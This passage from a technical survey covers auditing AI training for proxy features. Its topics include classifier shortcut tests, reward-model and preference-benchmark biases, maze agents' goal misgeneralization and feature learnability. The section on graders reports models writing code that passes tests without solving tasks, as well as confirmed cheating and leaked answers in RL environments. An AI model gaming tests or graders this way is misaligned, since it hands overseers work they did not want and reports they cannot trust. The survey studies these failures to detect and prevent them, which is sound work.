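3. A statistical test looks for associations between features and labels in 70% of the examples, with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, and repeats the test on the other 30%. The odds ratio must be at least 1.5 both times. The pipeline keeps the ten features that score best on strength, frequency and precision.
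4. A screen looks at examples where the feature is present but the correct label is not the one associated with it. It checks whether the trained classifier still predicts the associated label unusually often.
5. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the feature without changing the correct label. If the classifier's probability for the associated label then falls by more than three percentage points on average, and the fall is statistically significant, the classifier relies on the feature.

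The same line of code counts a feature in the data, finds the conflicting examples and confirms that an edit removed the feature. It is harder to ensure that an edit keeps the correct label, so the second language model labels each rewritten example without seeing the original label. A person checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 had kept the correct label.

The conflicting examples in stage 4 resemble distinguishing levels. They are easy to find, but they did not narrow the list here, since all ten features passed the screen for both BERT and RoBERTa. Passing the screen does not establish that a classifier relies on the feature itself. For example, it may predict "contradiction" too often when "never" is present because of something else that tends to accompany the word. The edits confirmed nine of the features for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The table shows five of the ten.

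| Feature | Associated label | Odds ratio | Fall in BERT's probability (points) | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences share more than two words | Follows | 3.49 | 15.0 | Both |
| Second sentence is over 1.5 times as long | Neither | 3.26 | 11.1 | Both |
| Negation word in second sentence | Contradicts | 2.86 | 7.9 | Both |
| "There" or "is" in first sentence, "no" in second | Contradicts | 5.39 | 6.8 | BERT only |
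| "Always" or "every" in first, "never" or "no" in second | Contradicts | 10.01 | 7.4 | Neither |

The feature in the last row has the highest odds ratio of the ten but failed the test, and Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a strong correlation in the data does not guarantee that a model relies on the feature. The conclusion is sound, but this feature is weak evidence for it. Removing the feature lowered BERT's probability almost as much as removing negation words did, but because the feature is rare, the test had only 27 edited examples, compared with 421 for negation words. By the paper's estimate, a test with so few examples would detect an effect this large only about a third of the time. An auditor should record a result like this as undecided.

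RoBERTa provides better evidence. On the same edited examples, its probabilities moved by less than three points in every training run for three features that BERT relied on.

### When is a correlated feature part of the task?

In two collections of film reviews, the statistical stage selected words such as "terrible" and "superb". Thirteen of the 20 selected features appeared in enough examples to test, and BERT relied on none of them. Removing them changed its probabilities by less than one point on average. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because such words correlate with the label by expressing the opinion the classifier has to detect. The edits also had to leave the opinion unchanged, so other words in the review still conveyed it.

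The pipeline found more confounds in CivilComments, a collection of online comments that people labeled as toxic or not. Six of the ten selected features involved words for religious, racial or sexual identity, and together covered six of the eight identity groups that the collection's creators had marked by hand. A simpler method that picked the ten words most associated with toxicity found only insults.

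All ten features passed the reliance test for both classifiers. But the largest effect, a fall of about 67 points in BERT's probability, came from removing insults such as "idiot", which are arguably part of what makes a comment toxic. The tests show that a classifier uses a feature, though somebody still has to decide whether the designers wanted it to. Each measured effect is an upper limit on the feature's own effect, because the edits usually removed several features from a comment at once.

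The pipeline can't express every feature as a line of code. It can count headings or look for an apology, but it has no simple test for a condescending tone or a political slant. A full run on MNLI costs only about $10 in fees.

### Correlations in a preference benchmark

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the first three stages on RewardBench2, a benchmark for reward models. Its six subsets each cover a different kind of request.

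| Subset | Feature | Goes with | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Request involves personal information and answer has a refusal phrase | Preferred answer | 161 |
| Safety | Apologetic words such as "sorry" | Preferred answer | 25.5 |
| Math | "Let me help you solve this step by step" | Preferred answer | 22.7 |
| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected answer | 6.39 |
| Factuality | Section headings | Preferred answer | 2.83 |
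| Ties | Much longer than the prompt | Rejected answer | 2.00 |
| Precise_IF | None of 95 candidates passed | | |

This run tested no reward model, so the correlations it found in the benchmark are not evidence that any model relies on them. However, a reward model that had learned to favor apologies could score well on the Safety subset without distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

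The direction of a correlation also depends on the dataset. Long answers tended to lose in the Focus subset, although people often worry that reward models favor them. An auditor can't assume that a well-known bias has the same direction in every dataset.

The run may have found nothing in Precise_IF because the preferred answers share no surface feature, or because they share one that the lines of code could not express. The results don't show which explanation is right. The first is plausible because this subset tests whether an answer obeys a precise instruction, and a feature that makes one answer correct may be irrelevant to the next.

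In the Ties subset, the name of a Hogwarts house from *Harry Potter* was significantly associated with preferred answers, with an odds ratio of 3.6. Presumably a few prompts with several correct answers produced this association. The auditor should therefore treat each prompt as a block, like each run of an agent.

### Finding features without naming them first

Movva and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find how answers differ, instead of asking a language model for ideas. They turned both answers in each pair into embeddings and subtracted one from the other. The autoencoder then described each difference using only about four of 32 features. For each feature, a language model compared five pairs in which the feature was strong and then named it. The researchers kept a name only if a second model, given the name alone, could predict where the feature would appear in other pairs.

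To find out which features people preferred, they used logistic regression, as Peli and Alex did for the maze agent. The regression predicted which answer won from the strength of a feature and the difference in length between the answers. Including length prevents a feature such as "gives examples" from appearing preferred merely because examples make an answer longer. But it also keeps length-like features off the list, so an auditor should fit the regression both with and without length.

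The method recovered much of the information that predicts raters' choices. Across seven datasets, its features achieved about two thirds of an ordinary reward model's improvement over guessing. When raters had explained their choice in writing, the explanation matched a feature active in that pair 60% of the time, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. These results cover only subjective requests, because the researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers.

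Different groups of raters had conflicting preferences. In votes from LMArena, a website where visitors compare chatbots, an answer that refused the request was 31 percentage points less likely to win. In HH-RLHF, an older collection of ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness, an answer that complied with a violent or illegal request was 14 points less likely to win. Reddit users favored slang and jokes, which raters in other datasets disliked. Developers often combine such datasets, so a feature can correlate positively with reward in one part of the training data and negatively in another.

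### Wrong labels and ambiguous labels

When LMArena voters preferred another response to a refusal, that response was often toxic. If the designers want a model to refuse harmful requests, the reward is wrong in those pairs, and collecting more varied pairs from the same voters would not help. Movva and colleagues relabeled the harmful examples, and a reward model trained on the corrected data scored 37% higher for safety on RewardBench2 with no loss in overall performance. However, apologetic wording correlates with the preferred answer in that benchmark, so some of the gain could come from the model rewarding refusal phrases rather than identifying harm more accurately.

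The Safety subset of RewardBench2 is closer to the ambiguous case. An answer that declines to reveal someone's personal information should be preferred, so the labels can be correct in every pair and still not distinguish "protect private information" from "apologize". Distinguishing them requires new pairs, such as a polite apology and a useful answer in response to the same harmless question.

Length can be either kind of problem. The labels are right but ambiguous if long answers win because they contain more useful information, and wrong if raters prefer long answers even when the extra text is padding. The auditor can find out which by giving the original raters pairs in which the longer answer is clearly worse. Adding these newly labeled pairs to the training data should weaken the confound if the raters choose the shorter answers, but would strengthen it if they choose the longer ones.

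### What does a trained reward model rely on?

A reward model is trained on preference data and then used to train the language model, so the features it relies on need to be tested separately. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to explain why a reward model scored one answer above another. Each explanation identifies a behavior that is more pronounced in the higher-scoring answer. A second language model then adds the behavior to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. The explanation passes if the lower-scoring answer's score rises and the higher-scoring answer's score falls. The researchers trained the explainer on both passing and failing explanations.

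The two-way test is stricter than removal alone. Removing any feature may lower an answer's score simply by making the answer clumsier, but clumsy editing is unlikely to also raise the other answer's score.

For the reward model FsfairX-LLaMA3, 48.4% of the trained explainer's explanations passed, compared with 35.6% of GPT-4o's and 21.1% of those from an earlier method that chose from a fixed list of attributes. The ranking was the same for two other reward models. More than half of even the best explainer's explanations were therefore wrong, or at least unconfirmed.

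From just 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B, the method produced six suspected biases:

- padding
- polished language
- repeating details from the prompt
- mentioning related topics
- assertive wording
- precise statements of uncertainty

These features are more specific than "length" or "confidence", and some would be hard to write as a line of code. For example, "You can expect around 70% accuracy" and "You may anticipate an accuracy level of approximately 70%" have the same content but differ in polish.

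He and colleagues then added these features to rejected answers and continued training the reward models on the modified data. RM-Mistral's score on a test of resistance to such tricks rose from 70.2% to 78.7%, but the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so only 2.5 of the 8.5 points came from targeting the suspected biases. The targeted data added 3.1 points for FsfairX and 0.4 for a third model that had started with a higher score.

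Reward models can also keep biases that researchers have known about for years. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five high-quality reward models and still found biases related to length, flattery and overconfidence. They also found two new biases, one toward the style of particular language models and one related to the order of the answers.

### Looking inside reward models

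Researchers can also apply sparse autoencoders to the reward model itself. An early example is *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* (Riggs and Brinkmann, 2024), which examined a reward model trained on part of HH-RLHF. Riggs and Brinkmann estimated how much each of 32,000 features in a layer affected the score, then checked the most important ones by removing them. The model gave lower scores to answers that contained web addresses or the words "I don't know", and higher scores when an exchange of "Thank you" and "No problem!" surrounded the answer.

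A reader traced two of these features to the training data by counting the pairs in which only one answer contained the feature. "https://" appeared only in the rejected answer in 940 pairs and only in the preferred answer in 199. For "I don't know", the counts were 230 and 165. The imbalance for "https://" is strong enough to explain the model's bias against web addresses, although raters preferred the answer with the address in 17% of those pairs. The imbalance for "I don't know" is much weaker. Perhaps the language models that wrote the answers often invented web addresses, and raters rejected the answers for being false. The labels would then be right, and the web address would be a confounded feature.

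Removing the features rarely accounted for the whole difference in score, so the model probably used related features too. Riggs and Brinkmann also looked only at the 2,000 pairs with the largest score differences, so they probably missed some features. Another reader asked whether people could find the same biases just by reading and editing high-scoring answers. The post does not compare the two approaches. Riggs replied that the features help isolate an effect, because an edit meant to shorten an answer may also remove its final punctuation, and the autoencoder can reveal the second change.

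Later work has built on this approach. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Instability in Reward Models*, use sparse autoencoders to detect and reduce unstable preferences. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds sparse autoencoder features into the reward model and sorts them into positive and negative, depending on whether they agree or conflict with human preferences. One positive feature responds to ethical considerations such as privacy. The sorting is based on correlation and does not test whether the reward model relies on a feature.

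To find out whether a language model has learned to exploit the biases of the reward model that scored it in training, the auditor has to examine the language model's own answers, as Eisenstein and colleagues did.

### How often do graders accept the wrong work?

The first step for graded tasks is to check that the grader is right. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked language models to write code changes that passed a task's tests without solving the problem. He used 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs, and ran each change that passed alongside the reference solution to see whether they behaved differently.

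With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 22.4% of the tasks accepted a change that behaved differently from the reference. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, the average over three runs was 57.8%. The rate therefore depends on the attacker as well as the tests, and an audit with an older model may find fewer such tasks than a newer model would. Behaving differently from the reference is not always wrong, and only 21.8% of tasks accepted a change from the stronger attacker that differed on a case described in the bug report.

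Comparison with the reference is essential. When the attacker could see none of the reference solution, 31% of its supposed tricks were the correct solution.

Deliberate attacks show what is possible, so Rajan also examined data that developers had used for training. Each example was included because its code had passed the tests. Of 873 examples used to train one open coding model, 19.4% had code that behaved differently from the reference on a case the task described. A language model judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong and the remaining differences to be harmless or unclear. A second model's review put the range at 6.4% to 10.5%. In another training set, 5.4% of examples were judged wrong. No person labeled these cases, so the exact rates are uncertain.

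Repairing a grader to reject wrong solutions can make it reject correct ones too. When language models wrote new tests to block the wrong solutions, 61.9% of those tests also rejected the reference solution. A language-model judge was unreliable at deciding which tests worked, even after the faulty ones had been filtered out. Running every new test on both the reference and the wrong solution showed which tests worked. In later work, this process produced a working test for 290 of 324 wrong solutions.

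Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a similar audit inside a large training project. A coding agent attempts each task four times. An auditing agent then reads all four attempts, works out what a correct solution requires, and compares its own verdicts with the rewards. The tests may be too lenient if it judges a rewarded attempt wrong, or too strict if it judges an unrewarded attempt right. The developers also run the tests eight times to check that the result doesn't vary by chance.

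They then had another agent search the tasks for ways to get the reward without doing the work, fixed what it found, and repeated the search until it found nothing more. During training, confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of attempts, not counting any cheating the monitoring missed.

Even extensive checks before training miss some problems. The developers of *Avalon-M1* audited their environments in advance and still made 305 fixes across 114 code repositories during the run. Sixty environments had revealed some form of the reference answer to the model.

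Nearly all these findings concern a wrong reward. The grader gave full marks to work the designers did not want, or to correct work the agent had copied. The designers therefore have to repair the grader or remove the leaked answer.

### Confounds among graded tasks

A grader can also judge every case correctly and still reward a simple substitute for the task. In one *Avalon-M1* environment, 93% of the visible test cases of one type had the same expected outcome, so a program that always gave that outcome would be right in all of those without doing any of the work. The other 7% are comparable to distinguishing levels with α = 0.07. In another environment, a constant answer scored 75% as much as the best honest solution, and 53 of 225 sessions ended with exactly that score.

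The developers found such problems by looking for many sessions with an identical score. One of their remedies was to replace the share of correct answers with *Youden's J*:

J = (share of positive cases judged positive) + (share of negative cases judged negative) − 1

A program that always gives the common outcome is right about all of one group and none of the other, so J = 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. A program that is right in 90% of each group has J = 0.8. Under the original scoring, the first program would have scored 93% and the second 90%. The developers also added automatic checks that trivial answers score close to zero. An auditor can do the same for any grader before training starts.

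Other confounds come from features that stay constant across training tasks. A language model works through a *harness*, the software that gives it tools and manages its conversation. If every training task uses the same harness, the model may learn strategies that depend on it, even if the graders are accurate. Xiaomi therefore trained a model with several simple harnesses and tested it with three unfamiliar ones. Its average success rate with those three rose from about 50% to 66% during training, and the gap between familiar and unfamiliar harnesses narrowed. This is good evidence that the model's skill carried over, but weaker evidence about its goals, because the test measured only whether it completed the tasks.

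## Which correlated features do agents tend to learn?

Two features that match reward equally closely in training can carry different risks, because networks learn some features more readily than others. For example, all 100 of Scimeca and colleagues' shape classifiers relied on color, although three other features predicted the label just as well. *Learnability* is how readily a given network learns a feature under a given training method. Some papers call it salience, availability or extractability.

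Langosco and colleagues expect agents to prefer proxies that are simpler or *denser* (offering success more often). They illustrate this with evolution, which selects for leaving descendants but produced humans who tend to care more about food and love. They did not test the effect of density separately.

### Easy features can beat more reliable ones

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separated how reliably a feature predicts the label from how easily a network can extract it. They generated data in which two hidden numbers each predicted the label, and made one stronger in the input. When both were right 90% of the time, networks favored the stronger one. When the stronger one was right only 85% of the time but had 64 times the strength, networks still relied on it more than an ideal classifier would. This bias toward the stronger number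 grew with network depth and was small in linear models.

When the colors of a circle and a square both predicted a picture's label, a standard image network favored the color of the larger object, even when the smaller object's color was more reliable. Copying a feature also strengthens it, which may be why extra layers for the dish made the agents in Cheese on a Dish more prone to misgeneralize. An auditor who ranks features by correlation alone can therefore misjudge which ones an agent is most likely to learn.

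Speed of learning offers one explanation. In a simplified model of a very wide network, the training error splits into separate parts, and each part shrinks in proportion to e^(−ηλt), where t is training time, η is the learning rate and λ depends on the network and the data. If λ is five times as large for one feature as for another, 40% of the slower feature's error remains when only 1% of the faster one's does. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, turn this into a score for availability:

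A(K, g) = gᵀKg / (‖g‖² ‖K‖)

Here g lists the feature's value, +1 or −1, in each training example. K is a table of how much a training step on one example changes the network's output on another, and ‖K‖ is its overall size. The score is high if a training step on one example with the feature also moves the network's output in the same direction on other examples that have the feature.

On Waterbirds and a set of celebrity photographs, this score was higher for the shortcut than for the correct label. But the researchers had already identified the shortcuts from the trained network's predictions, so the score matched a known outcome rather than predicting one. They also found that the score can miss a shortcut when a stronger one dominates. Many methods for removing spurious features assume that these features are learned faster or have simpler representations, an assumption that *SGD Provably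 Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) describes as tenuous.

### Colored shapes in mazes

Brown and Young studied which features reinforcement learning agents learn. Their mazes were 8-by-8 grids, each containing a goal object such as a red cross. The agent gained 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for every other move. The walls and the object's position changed in every episode, but its color and shape stayed the same, so the two were perfectly confounded.

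The researchers combined three colors (black, red and blue) with four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring) to make 12 possible goals, and trained one agent on each. They then trained copies of each agent on each of the eight red or black goals, which produced 96 more agents. Their first analysis covers these 108 agents. Adding agents that had trained with a second, worthless object in the maze brought the total to 298.

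In each of the 276 test environments, an agent played 100 episodes with a different pair of objects. Some had a color or shape that had never been part of a goal. Training did not determine how an agent should choose between such objects, so its choices could have been inconsistent. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score V, like a chess rating, so that the probability of choosing A over B was

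1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

A 200-point lead means an object has a 76% chance of being chosen over the other. Each agent's scores were fitted to three quarters of its object pairs. Among the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.73% of cases.

Shape usually influenced these choices more than color did. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, which was also the color of the walls, had the weakest. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Auditors therefore have to compare particular shapes with particular colors instead of assuming that agents learn shape.

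Preferences from the first stage of training often persisted after the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly favored blue objects and diamonds, although its second goal was neither blue nor a diamond. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent learned new features less strongly. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross had a much weaker preference for crosses than one trained only on a red cross.

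An agent's reward often dropped when its goal changed, but sometimes it did not, because the agent was already pursuing a feature of the new goal. An auditor can search training logs for goal changes after which reward stayed high. In those cases, the agent was probably relying on something that the old and new goals have in common.

Brown and Young trained each agent with only one random seed, so the averages across agents are better evidence than any single case.

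### Predicting preferences from training history

To predict these preferences, Brown and Young developed a model called *latent policy gradients*. It represents an agent by ten numbers, w, instead of the 4.8 million weights in its network. An object is a list φ of ten zeros and ones that records its color and shape. The object's value to the agent, and the probability that the agent reaches it when it is the only object in the maze, are

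v = φ · Sw and P = e^v / (1 + e^v)

The *saliency matrix* S controls how quickly each feature gains value and how much training on one feature changes the value of another. With two objects, a and b, the probability of reaching a first is e^(v_a) / (1 + e^(v_a) + e^(v_b)), where the 1 in the denominator stands for reaching neither.

The model simulates training by adjusting w to make the agent more likely to reach its goal. A constant, τ, keeps that probability below certainty. The gradient, which gives the direction and size of each adjustment, is

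(1 − τv) · P(1 − P) · Sᵀφ

It always points along Sᵀφ and becomes zero when v = 1/τ. If a stage of training continues to that point, the result is

w_new = w_old + (1/τ − v_old) · Sᵀφ / ‖Sᵀφ‖²

This is a projection that moves w the shortest distance to a point where the goal has a value of 1/τ. A second stage starts where the first ended and makes only the smallest change the new goal requires, so old preferences persist.

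The fitted value of τ is 0.698, so training raises the goal's value to 1.43. The effect of one feature on another depends on the matrix SSᵀ, whose fitted entries are 4.516 for red with itself, 8.882 for cross with itself and −0.414 for red with cross. For a red cross, ‖Sᵀφ‖² is 4.516 + 8.882 − 2 × 0.414 = 12.57. The fitted model starts agents with a slight aversion to objects, but if all values start at zero instead, red gets (4.516 − 0.414) / 12.57, or 33%, of the goal's value and cross gets 67%, so their values become 0.47 and 0.97.

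Repeating the calculation for other training histories gives this table:

| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| Red diamond | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.63 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.03 | 0.82 | 0.40 |

In the third row, a red cross is already worth 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60 when the second stage begins, so its value has to rise by only 0.83. Cross gets 67% of that increase, or 0.56, and ends at 0.36. Diamond's value hardly changes. The last two rows have the same goals in a different order, but cross ends with more than twice the value when it comes first. Brown and Young found a similar order effect in real agents when the two goals shared a feature.

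Using only the training history, the fitted model correctly identified the preferred object in 87.71% of clear choices, compared with 77.28% for a version that used only the last stage. Part of this accuracy came from predicting how often agents would reach any object. Excluding episodes in which the agent reached neither object lowered the figures to 79.03% and 71.69%. A version that included both stages but ignored their order was almost as accurate as the full model, at 87.10% with those episodes and 78.58% without them, so order explained little of the overall variation.

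The model also worked for training histories it had not been fitted to. Its average error on these was 0.153, compared with 0.151 when it was fitted to all the data and 0.368 for uniform guessing. But the saliency matrix comes from the behavior of trained agents, so to use the model elsewhere, an auditor would first have to train and test a family of agents with the features they wanted to study. The model would give no estimate for a feature they had not included.

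### Color against shape

Brown and Young's results seem to conflict with the yellow-line experiment by Langosco and colleagues. In that experiment, the agent chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of 102 episodes, not counting those where it had to cross the line to reach the gem.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the software used for that result shrinks each image from 512 to 64 pixels across before the agent receives it. In a sample of 100 levels, this made lines disappear about half the time and gems about 20% of the time, so the agent often could not have chosen the line. The objects that remained covered only one to four pixels, so they had little detectable shape. Brown and Young drew each cell of their mazes at 16 by 16 pixels, which may explain part of the difference.

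Visibility explains only part of agents' preferences. In Ramanauskas and Şimşek's simplified mazes, both objects were always visible, yet most of the 100 agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line. Preferences were more divided when the line was green. The background probably contributed to this difference, because the maze textures differ in brightness across the red, green and blue channels. On a plain black background, the results for red and green lines were much more similar. Scenery unrelated to the goal can therefore affect how readily an agent learns a color.

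One experiment contradicts even the explanation that an agent's preference depends on the color channel it uses to find the line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only the red channel shows the line. They expected these agents to keep choosing lines, but the agents split roughly evenly between a yellow line and a red gem. They could not explain this result.

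Random seeds also produced rare exceptions. Among 512 agents trained on a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. An auditor who trained ten copies would have about a 2% chance of getting one like it. Auditors can therefore use learnability to predict what most agents will do, but not to determine what a particular agent has learned.

### Extractability in language models

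A language model begins fine-tuning with features it has already learned in pretraining, and some are easier to use than others. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, measured this with *minimum description length*, or MDL. Suppose two people have the same texts, but only one knows which texts contain a certain feature. The first person sends these labels to the second in blocks. After each block, both train the same classifier on the labels sent so far and use it to compress the next block. The total cost in bits is

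MDL = Σ −log₂ p(correct label)

where p is the probability that the current classifier gives to the correct label. A label costs 1 bit if the classifier can only guess and about 0.01 bits if it is 99% sure. A feature that the classifier learns quickly therefore has a low MDL. Relative extractability is MDL(s) / MDL(t), where s is the confounded feature and t is the intended one. A ratio above 1 means that the intended feature is easier to extract.

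Lovering and colleagues trained models to recognize grammatical sentences in 20 artificial datasets. In one, the verb had to agree with its subject (the intended feature), but grammatical sentences also began with words such as "often" (the confounded feature). The researchers added ungrammatical sentences with the confounded feature and recorded what share of the data these sentences had to make up before the model was almost perfect. This share tended to be smaller when the intended feature was easier to extract relative to the confounded one. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. The researchers note that this correlation does not establish that extractability causes a model to use a feature.

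Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, tested whether the same holds for reinforcement learning. GPT-2 continued film reviews and was rewarded for positive text if the prompt contained the intended feature and for negative text otherwise. In one task, the intended feature was a rating above 6 out of 10 and the confounded feature was the word "review". The word had an MDL of 117 bits and the rating 207 bits, a ratio of 0.57.

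The researchers varied p, the share of training prompts that had the confounded feature without the intended one. These prompts are like distinguishing levels, so p corresponds to α. The last column gives the value of p a model needed to earn high reward on these prompts.

| Intended feature | Confounded feature | MDL(s) / MDL(t) | p needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces near the start | Hyphen at the start | 0.19 | 0.5 |
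| High rating | The word "review" | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| "Film" instead of "movie" | "A" at the start | 0.65 | 0.01 |
| Hyphen at the start | Even number of spaces near the start | 5.64 | 0 |

The first and last tasks use the same two features with their roles reversed. The model learned the hyphen without any evidence against the alternative when the hyphen was the intended feature, but when it was the confounded feature, half of the training prompts had to contradict it for the model to learn the other feature. The same α can therefore be more than enough for one confound and far too small for another.

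A model could get high reward on these prompts without learning the intended goal. Training never included prompts with only the intended feature, and results on them were mixed. Some models may have learned to write positive text only when both features were present. With the counted spaces and p at 0.5, the model may have learned to write negative text every time. Cruz and colleagues tested only small, older models with one confounded feature at a time, and left out training runs that did badly on prompts with neither feature.

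### How much can an auditor predict before training?

An auditor can estimate extractability before fine-tuning because MDL can be measured on the starting model. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (Mehri and Schütze, 2026) supports this approach. Mehri and Schütze took facts that language models already knew, such as that Paris is in Europe, and gave each answer an arbitrary new label, such as "crab" for Europe. They fine-tuned a model on the labels of some places and tested it on others. The model generalized better if a linear classifier could predict the original answers from the model's activations before fine-tuning.

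Across 70 kinds of fact, the correlation was between 0.87 and 0.92 in each of 11 models. It was still 0.70 to 0.82 after the researchers controlled for how well the model recalled the facts, the number of answers and training examples, and how common the subjects were in pretraining text. The experiment shows which knowledge a model can build on, but it is less direct evidence about which proxy a model would learn because it did not test two perfectly confounded features against each other.

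Such measurements apply only to the model they were made on. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 copies of a small model on geometric facts about cities, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned the copies to calculate angles between cities in the same part of the world and tested them on cities from different parts. Accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, although the copies had almost the same pretraining error. For most copies, changing the fine-tuning seed made much less difference.

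A linear probe run before fine-tuning partly predicted which models would generalize best. The top tenth of models by probe results included 7 of the 15 that later generalized best, where chance would give one or two. Training two poor models to match a good one's internal activations raised their accuracy to 28% and 27%, while training them to match its outputs left it near 7%. Models that behave alike can therefore differ in what they learn from further training, so an auditor has to probe the exact model that will enter the next stage.

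Learnability scores are useful for ranking candidate proxies, but a low score is not enough reason to rule one out. The scores are most reliable for the same network and a similar task, and even then they predict tendencies across many models better than the outcome of a single training run.

Earlier training stages belong in the audit because they affect what a model can learn and what it keeps. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning failed to carry a skill over to a new kind of context if that context made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining data, even when it made up half of the later training, but succeeded at 1%. If pretraining leaves out the intended feature but includes a proxy, later training may only be able to build on the proxy. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites evidence that behaviors learned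 in pretraining are harder to remove than behaviors learned later.

An auditor should list the confounded features of every training stage. In Brown and Young's experiment, the second-stage mazes contained nothing blue, so an auditor who looked only at that stage could not have explained why the agent trained on a red cross went for blue objects.

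## Which candidates deserve a costly test?

An audit can produce more candidate proxies than a team can test. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) divides the resources an evaluation needs into those for developing it and those for running it. Developing a decorrelation test means creating situations that the level generator can't produce. Moving an object may take one line of code, but separating "red" from "ring" requires new objects, and someone has to check that the agent can still navigate around them.

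The number of episodes a test needs depends on how strong the agent's preference is. If an agent chooses one of two objects 90% of the time, about a dozen episodes are usually enough to rule out indifference. If it chooses that object 60% of the time, the auditor needs about 200.

Testing combinations of features takes more work, because an auditor who can keep or change each of five features has 2⁵ = 32 kinds of level to test. Brown and Young needed about 8.2 million test episodes to measure preferences for colors and shapes alone, and they trained each agent for 3 million steps per stage. A test of one agent applies only to that agent, so an auditor who wants to know what a training setup tends to produce also has to retrain, which takes more compute.

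### What a test is worth

Mougan and colleagues find no established method for weighing what an evaluation reveals against its burden. This section therefore ranks candidates using an ordinary *value-of-information* calculation, which health economists use to decide which research to fund. A test can be worth no more than the expected cost of uncertainty. According to *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market*, that cost depends on the probability that the current decision is wrong and on the consequences if it is.

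Suppose that deploying an agent with a certain proxy would do damage equivalent to 100 hours of work, and that retraining it to remove the proxy would take 20 hours. If there is a 10% chance that the agent has the proxy, deploying it untested loses 10 hours on average. With a perfect test, the designers would retrain only when necessary, which would take 2 hours on average, so the test is worth up to 8 hours of work. A test that detects the proxy only half the time is worth up to 4 hours.

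A candidate that is almost certainly a problem may need a repair more than a test. If the chance that it is a problem is 90%, the designers should retrain without testing, and a perfect test would save them only 2 hours. A perfect test saves the most time, 16 hours, when the chance is 20%, because deploying and retraining would then lose the same number of hours on average.

An auditor can apply this reasoning in six steps:

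1. Discard patterns that chance could easily explain.
2. Merge candidates that make the same predictions wherever the agent will be used.
3. Lower candidates whose average shortfall in training, αC, was large enough for training to punish.
4. Raise candidates based on features that the network learns easily.
5. Multiply by how often the proxy and the intended goal will part after deployment, and by the harm each time.
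6. Divide by the cost of the test.

Steps 3 to 6 give

priority = p · β · H / c

where p is the probability that the agent learned the proxy, β is the share of deployment levels in which the proxy and the goal part, H is the harm in each of those levels, and c is the cost of the test. The product pβH approximates the value of a perfect test if the designers would otherwise deploy the agent and a repair would cost little compared with the harm.

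The inputs have to be actual probabilities, losses and costs. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* criticizes an older method that multiplies ratings for severity, probability and detectability. A severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2 but not necessarily twice as bad, so the product has no clear meaning.

### Could the pattern be due to chance?

Step 1 applies to candidates found statistically, such as a group of similar errors, but not to constants in a generator's code, because those are not chance patterns.

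Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, introduced a procedure called *JANUS* for this step. It checks whether a language model really makes more errors, or fewer, on examples with a certain property:

1. Fix a list of yes-or-no features before looking at the errors, and split the examples into a discovery set and a holdout set.
2. For each feature, calculate the *lift* in the discovery set, which is the error rate with the feature minus the error rate without it.
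3. Make *decoys* by taking features from the list and shuffling their yes-or-no labels among the examples. A decoy has as many yes labels as the original feature, but any connection with the errors is accidental.
4. Choose the smallest lift, τ, at which the estimated share of false discoveries is at most 10%, and keep every feature whose lift is at least that large in either direction.
5. Confirm a feature if its lift in the holdout set has the same sign and is at least 10 percentage points, with enough examples in both groups.

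The estimate in step 4 is

FDP(τ) = (L / K) · D(τ) / max(1, R(τ))

where L is the number of real features, K is the number of decoys, and R(τ) and D(τ) are the numbers of each that reach the threshold. Suppose 6 of 10 features and 8 of 200 decoys reach it. Since 4% of the decoys passed by chance, about 0.4 of the 10 features should too. Dividing 0.4 by 6 gives an estimated false share of 7%, so the threshold is acceptable.

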